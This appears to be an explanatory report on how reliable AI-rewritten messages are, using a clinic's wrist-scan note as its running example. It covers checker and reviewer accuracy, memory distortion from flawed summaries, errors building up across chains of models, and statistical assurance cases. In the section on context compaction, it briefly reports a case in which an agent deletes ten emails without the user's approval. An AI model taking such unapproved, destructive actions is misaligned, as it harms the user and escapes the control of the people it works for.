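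In their audit, which is easier to interpret, they looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in the four benchmarks. An annotator checked up to 25 of them per benchmark against the source and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as real errors. This suggests that roughly 30% of the summaries labelled faithful in the worst benchmark were unfaithful. Some of the errors were stray website text rather than made-up claims.

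The paper attributes this to annotators forgiving a small error in a mostly accurate summary, but they may have missed the error. An annotator who overlooks half of all bad sentences is more likely to reject a summary with three of them than a summary with one, so the labels would again look like an average. Under either explanation, readers are most likely to accept an inaccurate summary when only one sentence is wrong.

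Atasoy and colleagues approached the same problem by collecting cases where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the benchmark label didn't all agree. Two of the paper's authors then re-judged 141 of these cases. When both models disagreed with the benchmark label, the two authors usually sided with the models, in 15 of 21 cases on one benchmark and 55 of 63 on the other.

The adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both had reported an error against the label, but in only 27 of the 40 where both had found none. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on the smaller benchmark rose from 88% to 96%.

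That 96% is probably too high. The adjudicators saw the models' reasons and the exact phrases the models had flagged, which could have swayed them. They also never reviewed cases where both models agreed with the original label, so any error that all three missed counted as a success for the models. Even so, in both papers human annotators tended to miss errors, so some of a checker's apparent false alarms are real errors.

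*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that labels produced by a language model also contain mistakes, which vary with the example. In one case from *Just Ask Jev*, a response added "which killed 224 people" to a story whose source gave no such figure. The benchmark counted the response as sound because the judge that labelled it had missed the addition.

### Reviewers who have the source

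Human review can remove many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which a reader can spot without knowing what the speaker said. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence, so they are harder to catch this way.

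Reviewers also don't check everything. In the *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* survey, clinicians who used AI to draft documents said they verified 70% of the text on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. If 5% of documents each contained one error, errors were spread evenly through the text, and reviewers caught every error in the part they checked, 1.5% of documents would still contain an error. Clinicians may do better by concentrating on risky passages, but the survey couldn't determine whether they do. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors checked more, so clinicians may check a more reliable tool's output less.

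Even an expert who reads everything can miss errors, because a suggestion can change what they see. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

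| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the source image in front of them, and the very experienced ones still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than checking whether a letter says "10 days", so the effect on someone comparing two texts is probably smaller. The experiment also included many more wrong suggestions than a good summariser would produce. But it shows that an expert who looks at the source after seeing the AI's answer isn't checking that answer independently.

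Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients are in a similar position. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, mostly of GPT-4 and other models that are now old. In one study, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The cases were made up, and the 7% includes drafts with bad advice as well as those with unfaithful statements.

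In real use, most doctors didn't send the drafts as they were. Staff in one hospital system used 17.5% of them at first, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. The staff may have been careful, or the drafts may not have been much use. Better drafts would need fewer changes, and reviewers might then get used to sending them unread. People can also be wrong when they disagree with an AI. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study of hospital quality data in which human staff were wrong in nearly half of their disagreements with an AI.

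Checking also takes time. In another study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying to them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can give doctors more editing to do. If careful review takes as long as writing the message, a clinic saves time only when its staff review less carefully.

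Omissions can be hard to catch even when the reader has the source. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found relatively more missing safety advice and missed referrals to urgent care when clinicians had started from an AI draft. To notice these omissions, a busy clinician has to stop editing and ask what else the patient needs to know.

### Making errors easier to notice

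Many products attach a citation to each statement so that readers can check it. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that the citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM give access to the source but don't show which statements are doubtful. It proposes an interface that directs reviewers to the suspicious parts of a summary. The adjudication results suggest why this could work, since people who saw the exact phrase and a reason accepted nearly every error that both models had reported.

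One drawback of highlighting is that reviewers may assume unhighlighted text is correct. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* reports a related experiment with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Wrong AI predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored much of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw no prediction were more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated, though this held only for clinicians new to AI, not for experienced ones. A patient might similarly assume that a claim missing from a filtered summary doesn't matter.

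The way reviewers make corrections also matters. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft themselves or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. With only nine doctors, the evidence is thin, but the result makes sense because a model may change something that was right each time it rewrites an answer.

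Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a simpler change, asking reviewers to judge each sentence instead of the whole summary. A single approval button for a whole message encourages reviewers to rely on their overall impression and miss an individual error. A short checklist of what every message must contain, such as when to come back, would help them notice omissions. Both changes make each review take longer.

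### Reviewers who only remember the source

Sometimes the reviewer witnessed the event but has no record to compare with the summary. A doctor may check a note drafted from a conversation that morning, and police officers in several American states file reports that software drafts from body camera audio, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). An officer who doesn't replay the recording has to check the report from memory.

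Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how an inaccurate summary affects that memory. They first measured how inaccurate such summaries are, using two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and write at least 300 words.

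All 20 summaries contained mistakes, between 7 and 21 each, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles. Two clips and one prompt can't establish a general error rate, and understanding video is a different task from summarising text. But when a fluent summary of at least 300 words leaves out the collision, nobody can detect the omission from the summary alone.

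In the second part, people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary that named either the correct sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two options, so guessing would give 50% on average. The analysis included 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. They remembered other details well, and 96.6% correctly remembered whether it was day or night.

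The researchers planted the wrong sign by editing AI-generated summaries, so the experiment shows the effect of one plausible error, not of the errors the models made. The measured difference may also include the benefit of an accurate summary, which could have reminded people of a sign they had forgotten. Nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes, and a reviewer who expects errors might do better. However, *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that telling participants an AI had written the summary did not protect them.

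The result fits decades of research on eyewitnesses. In experiments published in 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident and produced the same kind of error by mentioning the wrong sign afterwards. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which conversations with misleading chatbots gave people more false memories and made them less confident in their accurate ones. That combination is especially bad for reviewers, who have to trust their own memory over the text to correct it.

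Memory still helps when it is fresh and the reviewer knows the detail well. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians who review AI-drafted notes of their own consultations often correct names, doses and details of tests. These edits show what the clinicians noticed, but not how many errors they missed. Someone who has to review from memory would do better to write down the important points before reading the draft, so that the draft can't change their record of what was said. That record will still lack anything they have already forgotten.

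### Readers who have neither

A patient who receives only the rewritten wrist message cannot compare it with the source, even from memory. The patient can still catch errors that conflict with common knowledge or with the rest of the text. Copilot's answer about the pope, for example, contradicted itself by naming Francis as the current pope and also giving the date of his death. But "Your left wrist is sprained" is plausible, and so is a message that ends before the advice about another scan.

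Reader satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking accuracy. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 30 members of the public were more satisfied with AI replies to patients' questions than with clinicians' replies, but their satisfaction didn't necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the information. Patients can judge whether a message is clear and kind, but they can't tell whether it matches what the clinic said without seeing the clinic's own words.

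A warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't give patients those words either. A copy of the original message under the summary would be more useful, because patients could compare the two or show both to someone else. If a patient can't read the original, someone who can read both versions has to check them before the message arrives.

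## Whether errors build up when a message passes through several model steps

A message may pass through two models before anyone reads it. Rafi and colleagues describe a familiar exchange in which the sender has one model expand a few notes into formal prose, and the recipient has another condense that prose into a few points. Neither person sees both the notes and the summary.

Suppose a nurse types "no fracture L wrist, rescan 10 days if pain". The clinic's model turns this into a four-paragraph letter and adds that the patient has a sprain. The patient's chatbot then reduces the letter to "Your wrist is sprained, not broken. Have another scan in 10 days." Expanding the note leaves room for additions, and condensing the letter encourages omissions, such as the missing "if pain". Checking the chatbot's message against the letter would not catch the added sprain, because the letter mentions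 it, so the check would have to use the nurse's original note.

### A model as the channel

Rafi and colleagues propose replacing both steps with a system called LAAC, short for "LLM as a Communicator". It divides the work between three agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

1. The interview agent asks the sender what they want to communicate and requests clarification instead of guessing.
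2. The extraction agent turns the interview into a structured record, which the sender reviews and can correct.
3. The query agent answers the recipient's questions from the record alone, and should admit when the record doesn't contain the answer.

Nobody has to write or read a padded letter, and every recipient draws on the same record. But recipients have to know what to ask. A patient who asks only "Is my wrist broken?" could get a correct "No" and never hear about the second scan.

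Rafi and colleagues built a version for academic papers, with Claude in all three roles, and tried it on five published computer science papers. The records were about 85% to 90% accurate on abstracts and main contributions, but only 60% to 70% on detailed methods and statistical results. For example, an author's "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy". When the extraction agent processed the same interview ten times, a limitation the author had mentioned appeared in seven of the ten records. In a test with 50 questions, the query agent was accurate on 82% of those answered directly in the record, and it invented answers to 31% of those that couldn't be answered from the record.

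Such a small test shows that these failures happen but gives only a rough idea of how often. If about a third of the 50 questions were unanswerable, 31% would mean 5 out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate from 11% to 59%. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and because the ten runs used different randomness settings, it isn't the rate for any single setting.

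Rafi and colleagues think the gaps are engineering problems that can be solved with confirmation by the sender, links from each statement to the interview, explicit confidence levels, and human approval when the stakes are high. That may be right, but their tests measured the failures, not whether these remedies work. The design already includes review by the sender, but they don't report how many errors it removed.

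### If every step loses a little

They did observe that each handover between agents lost or distorted some information. The simplest way to model this is to suppose that each step keeps a claim intact with probability r, whatever happened at the other steps, and that a lost claim never comes back. The probability that the claim survives k steps is then

rᵏ.

With r = 0.95, three steps keep a claim with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86.

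| Steps | r = 0.99 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |

Each step can have a different r. If LAAC's record kept 65% of the details about a paper's methods, and the query agent answered correctly on 82% of the details it kept, a recipient who asked about the paper's methods would get the right answer about 53% of the time (0.65 × 0.82).

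The formula assumes that every claim is equally prone to error and that each step receives only the previous step's output. Experiments with long chains show what happens when some claims are more prone to error than others.

### Telephone games

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) ran 50-step versions with six models and 20 starting texts. In each chain, models had to either rephrase the text they received, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not whether individual claims survived.

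Texts drifted towards what the paper calls attractors, values that a chain approaches from many different starting points. The attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text and strongest when they had to continue it. It also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. A model's output after one step often didn't predict its output after fifty. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

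Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, did check the facts. They had small models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each version with the original. Chains through French lost facts slowly, while chains through Thai lost them several times faster. Here is what happened to one news item on its way through Thai:

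| Round | What the text reported |
|---|---|
| Original | A lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. |
| 2 | A stone slab fell off the lorry and damaged a car worth up to £50,000. |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock came loose from it. |
| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. |

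The number 50,000 is in every version, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

The hardest chain went through four languages in each round, and after ten rounds only 5.4% of the facts were still correct. Ten rounds are 50 translations, so by the formula, a loss of about 6% of the facts per translation would be enough to produce that result. At that rate, the formula predicts that almost no facts would be correct after 100 rounds, but the measured figure was 4%.

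Some chains stopped losing facts early. With the randomness close to zero, a chain through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stabilised, presumably because each further round returned the text nearly unchanged. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so current ones would probably do much better, at least in widely used languages.

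In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a task closer to summarising. At each step, the model received a text and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. The starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers ran 100 separate chains of 100 steps each and tracked 26 of the article's details.

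On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, in a text of about 50 words. The chains lost about two-thirds of the details in the first 20 steps and almost none after that. If every detail had been equally fragile, about 21 would still have been there after 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Half of the hedges and attributed claims, such as a councillor's argument that the timeline was unrealistic, were gone after one step. Quotes and percentages lasted little longer.

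The early losses matter most because everyday messages pass through two or three models rather than 100. A hedge with a half-life of one step would have about a one-in-eight chance of surviving three steps, while a detail with a half-life of 100 steps would have a 98% chance. The condition "if pain persists" may have a half-life closer to one step than to 100, though the study tracked only two hedges in one article, and an instruction to share the important parts encourages models to leave things out.

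The confidence expressed in a text also drifted. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to nearly the same moderate level of confidence. In another experiment, the original text gave three points of view on data privacy, and on average fewer than one remained after relaying. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

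### Twenty edits to one document

Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so a better test of accumulated damage is a task where nothing should be lost. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses such a task, with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, subtitles and crystallography. A model is told to make an edit, such as splitting an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it is told to reverse the edit, in this case by merging the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so a program can measure the damage without an answer key. Each of 19 models made ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits, working each time from the latest version of the document and never seeing the original again.

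The table compares the results for five models with the formula's predictions based on the first round trip. A score of 100% means the document came back with its meaning intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
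| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All five did better than the formula predicts, probably because some documents are much easier than others. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 10% in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 95%, so the formula would predict 60% after ten. The true average would be 67%, because the easy half would still be perfect. A short test can also mislead. In the table, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

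About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. With GPT-5.4, 14% of documents had at least one such failure after two edits, and 55% did after 20. Someone who finds the first few edits perfect therefore has little reason to trust the rest. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly corrupted it. Corruption is harder to notice because every item is still there but some are wrong.

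Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the context raised the same model's score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Unlike the library article, the documents never reached a stable core. In an extended test of 100 edits, the damage slowed but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

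Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) emphasises that this was a stress test with little human checking between steps, and that working products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. The researchers' own basic version with tools did slightly worse than the model alone, but they didn't design it to match a commercial product. Files of Python code, which has strict rules, lost less than 1% on average. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI's had improved from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so the best models of December probably lose less. Few messages go through 20 rewrites, but a patient's care plan might if a model updated it every day of a long hospital stay.

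### Going back to the original

Errors can also build up when an AI agent summarises its own work. When the history of a long task outgrows the model's context, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. Each later summary builds on the previous one. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents use compaction, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

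*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how long three rules lasted when they appeared only once in an agent's context. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The first summary kept 69% of the rules, and later ones kept well over 90% of those that remained, so here too the rules most easily lost went first. In real coding sessions, 81% of users' constraints survived one compaction. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

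In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent deletes ten emails without the user's approval after its context is compacted into a summary. The paper's remedy is to store constraints separately from the summary. A clinic could likewise keep the instruction about another scan in a field that no model rewrites.

Another remedy is to write each new version from the original instead of the previous version. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to work out. In one set-up, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain, and after eight rounds the chain had got only as far as the single agent after about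 four.

The length of the notes wasn't the main problem, since the games' designer could state all the rules of any game in 300 characters. When the agent writing a note could also read the full record of earlier rounds, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. The notes were no longer than before, but with one recent model they contained 47% of the rules instead of 24%. Asking for evidence or a structured list of what was known made little difference. An intermediary passing on a clinic's message has an easier task, because the message states the facts and they don't have to be discovered. The result applies more directly to a handover about a patient whose diagnosis is still uncertain, where a detail that seemed unimportant at first may later explain a symptom.

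Returning to the original makes k equal to 1 in the formula. If each step keeps 95% of claims, a third version written from the source keeps 95% rather than 86%. In the exchange at the clinic, this would mean attaching the nurse's notes to the letter so that the patient's chatbot could read them.

Confirmation by the sender raises r instead. If the sender restores a share c of the claims lost at each step, the chance that a claim survives the step becomes

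r + (1 − r)c.

With r = 0.95 and c = 0.6, each step keeps 98% of claims, and three steps keep 94%. Unlike most reviewers, a sender knows what the message was supposed to say, but usually sees only the first step. The nurse can approve the letter but not the chatbot's summary of it, and LAAC's sender can correct the record but not the query agent's later answers.

### When an error becomes the source

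The formula counts only the information a chain loses, but a chain can also add information. Once the letter says that the wrist is sprained, the sprain becomes part of the source for every later step, and a more faithful chatbot is more likely to pass it on. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent's errors can arise in intermediate steps, such as reading its surroundings or planning, and then spread and accumulate.

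Later models don't always state an inherited error as fact. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Yi Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate accounts of 12 facts. In one version, the articles from each round became part of the material for the next, while in the other, outside accounts took their place. After five rounds, the articles in the first version were 7.3 percentage points more likely to contain the complete false claim but 8.3 points less likely to endorse it. The models tended to present the error as something that someone else had reported.

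A careful reader might notice "according to one account", but the next model in the chain might drop those words, since hedges and quotes disappeared quickly from the library article. The set-up also made accuracy unusually difficult, because inaccurate accounts outnumbered accurate ones by three to one in the material that kept arriving from outside. In a second experiment, Yi Liu removed the false details from the earlier articles where possible. The next articles repeated the errors about as often as before, probably because the other accounts, most of them inaccurate, still contained them.

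## What assurance could realistically consist of

A clinic cannot truthfully promise that its rewritten messages will never contain an error, but it can make narrower promises, each of which needs different evidence.

| Promise to the patient | Evidence the clinic would need |
|---|---|
| The number of days in this message is the one the clinic wrote. | Inspection and tests of the program that copies it |
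| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 rewritten messages contain a serious error. | About 3,000 representative messages, compared with their sources, without a serious error |
| This message passed a check before release. | A log of the check, and a measurement of how many errors the checker misses |
| You can read the original. | A trial in which patients find and open it |
| If we discover an error in your message, we will tell you within two days. | Records of who received what, and a rehearsal |

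The first promise is a strict guarantee, since the copying program is short enough to read and test thoroughly. The second takes the most resources to support. The third is worth little without the measurement, because every message would pass a checker that approves everything.

### How many clean outputs a claim needs

The 3,000 messages in the second promise come from the limit of 3/n after n checks without an error, which statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, suppose each message independently has the same probability p of containing a serious error. The probability that n messages contain none is then

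(1 − p)ⁿ.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula to calculate the chance that a program fails at least once. To turn a clean test into an upper bound, we look for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

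p ≈ 3/n.

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages contain a serious error, the clinic needs to review about 30,000 representative messages and find no serious errors. If reviewers find any, the claim may still be true, but supporting it would take a larger sample.

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Messages needed for "under 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
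| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The clinic has to choose the sample size in advance. If it checks 30,000 messages, finds one error and then adds another 17,000 to reach the next row, it has given itself two chances to pass, and its confidence is lower than 95%.

A good service can easily fail this test. One that makes a serious error in 1 message in 20,000 has half the error rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 clean messages. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true error rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

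The test also depends on the reviewers. At three minutes a message, 30,000 comparisons take 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. If the reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, a clean run puts the limit at 1.25 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If they don't check for omissions, even a long run provides no evidence about them.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Observing the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

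They also tried extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. In data from six programs, removing the last bug needed to reach the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Part 7 of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a similar warning about very low failure rates, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

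Butler and Finelli describe an exception that fits an intermediary much better than an autopilot. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly, they can simulate years of use in a short time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, simulating the 1.1 million years takes 16 days. A supplier can likewise run thousands of archived messages through a model without waiting for patients to need scans. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing it.

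Looking back on their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt is then whether the "test oracle", the person or program that judges the output, is trustworthy. An automatic judge with FaithJudge's error rates would be a poor oracle for such tests, because it would wrongly flag about 3,900 of 30,000 sound summaries and miss about a fifth of the faulty ones.

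The 1993 paper itself, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explains how little a clean record reveals about the future. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 30,000 clean messages, such an observer should therefore give even odds that the next 30,000 will also be clean. The chance is 75% for the next 10,000 and about 9% for the next 300,000.

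An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could be more confident, but mostly because of that earlier belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the program will probably run for a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test starts. A supplier's record doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier whose last five models all met the target, that is 6/7, or about 86%.

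It may still be possible to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. In the later article, Littlewood and Strigini deny that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as some readers have thought. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. For an intermediary on narrow tasks, they can realistically show error rates of 1 in 1,000 or perhaps 1 in 10,000, but not one in a billion.

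### When the count starts again

Suppose reviewers find that the model sometimes drops "if pain persists", and the supplier changes the prompt to fix it. The earlier clean messages came from the old prompt, and the new one may cause an error that the old one didn't. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. The same problem applies to a new model version, which is a much bigger change than most fixes.

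The count also restarts when the use changes. A program's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate reliability in one environment from tests in another. A thousand error-free wrist messages are weak evidence that the same model will be reliable for letters from the cancer department or translations into Hindi.

Frequent model updates can therefore make strong claims impossible to support from live use. A clinic that sends 100 messages a day needs 30 days to collect 3,000 and 300 days to collect 30,000. If its supplier replaces the model every three months, the clinic can support a claim of 1 in 1,000 for part of each quarter, but never a claim of 1 in 10,000.

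An archive of old messages would speed this up. The clinic could run the old and new versions on the same sources, have a program compare the critical details, and ask reviewers to read only the messages that differ. That works well for dates and doses, but free text will often differ in harmless ways, so reviewers may have to reread most of it. The archive also stops being good evidence once the developers have adjusted the prompt to do well on it, so the clinic could keep some messages away from them. It could also choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version while they test the next one.

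### Measuring each stage separately

A single error rate doesn't show what to repair. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Dongxin Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, turns this familiar complaint into a theorem. It treats impossibility results as design specifications. Each should give engineers a limit they can calculate, the consequences of ignoring it, and a rule for building around it.

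Guo gives each stage of a k-stage system a quality between 0 and 1, and calls a score "diagnostically complete" if it determines the quality of every stage. Guo's theorem is that no single continuous score can do this when k is 2 or more, and that at least k independent scores are needed.

The two-stage case has a simple proof. If retrieval quality is one axis of a square and writing quality is the other, each point on a circle inside the square is a different combination of the two. The score changes smoothly around the circle and returns to its starting value, so on the way back it must repeat values it had on the way out. Two different combinations therefore get the same score. For example, if the score is the product of the two qualities, a system with retrieval at 0.9 and writing at 0.6 scores 0.54, and so does one with retrieval at 0.6 and writing at 0.9, although the first needs better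 writing and the second needs better retrieval.

Guo tested some common scores on 500 search questions. One version of the experiment replaced the best retrieved document with a worse one. Another kept the documents the same but replaced GPT-4o with a weaker model.

| Score | Original system | Worse retrieval | Weaker writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| ARES context relevance | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

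The faithfulness score fell by a similar amount in both cases, so a drop alone wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The relevance score, which measures the documents on their own, changed almost entirely in response to retrieval.

Separate scores also seemed to help people. In one study of a system with two planted faults, 3 of 11 practitioners who saw combined scores identified both faults, compared with 9 of another 11 who saw separate scores. The groups were small, and 4 of 10 people who saw no scores found both faults. In a second study, the share rose from 12.5% to 87.5% when 24 people moved from combined to separate scores, but they had already worked on the problem once, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

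The theorem is stricter than most operators need. A clinic rarely has to know the exact quality of every stage, and Guo agrees that one score can be enough to decide whether to launch. The theorem also requires the scores to measure different things, so five versions of answer accuracy wouldn't satisfy it for five stages. But the practical advice is sound and takes little effort to follow. The clinic can compare the completed form with the doctor's note, compare the rewrite with the form, and plant known errors to see how many the checker catches.

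Measurements of separate stages can also be combined into an overall limit. If three stages each introduce a serious error in at most 1 message in 1,000, then at most 3 in 1,000 messages contain one, whether or not the errors are independent. But if each of the three limits has 95% confidence, the combined limit is only guaranteed to have 85% confidence, so the clinic should still check some finished messages from end to end.

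### An assurance case for the wrist message

An assurance case is a document that states a claim about a system, the argument for that claim, the evidence for each step of the argument and the assumptions behind it. Its main advantage is that a critic can challenge a particular step. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people often combine several kinds of evidence for a system's reliability informally and unconvincingly. A written case makes it easier to find gaps in how the evidence was combined.

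For the clinic, the assurance could be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 rewritten wrist-scan messages give a patient a wrong follow-up instruction or leave one out. It would cover typed messages from one department, rewritten in plain English by one version of one model.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes: the model may split sentences and use an approved glossary, but may not add diagnoses, causes or advice. | 3,000 test messages without a serious error | Future messages resemble the test messages. |
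| Critical fields: a program copies the side, the finding, the interval and the whole condition for another scan. | Inspection of the code, and an automatic comparison of every message | The doctor completed the form correctly. |
| Abstention: if a field is empty, the doctor has added a note or the checker objects, the patient gets the original and a call. | Tests with planted errors and unusual notes | Staff have time to make the calls. |
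| Audits: someone compares 300 random messages a month with the originals, using a list of what each must contain. | Audit records | The auditor notices most serious errors. |
| Access: the clinic's own words appear under the rewrite. | A trial with patients | The patient, or someone who helps them, can read the original. |
| Correction: staff find everyone affected by a known error and contact them. | A rehearsal, and a log of messages and versions | The clinic has current contact details. |

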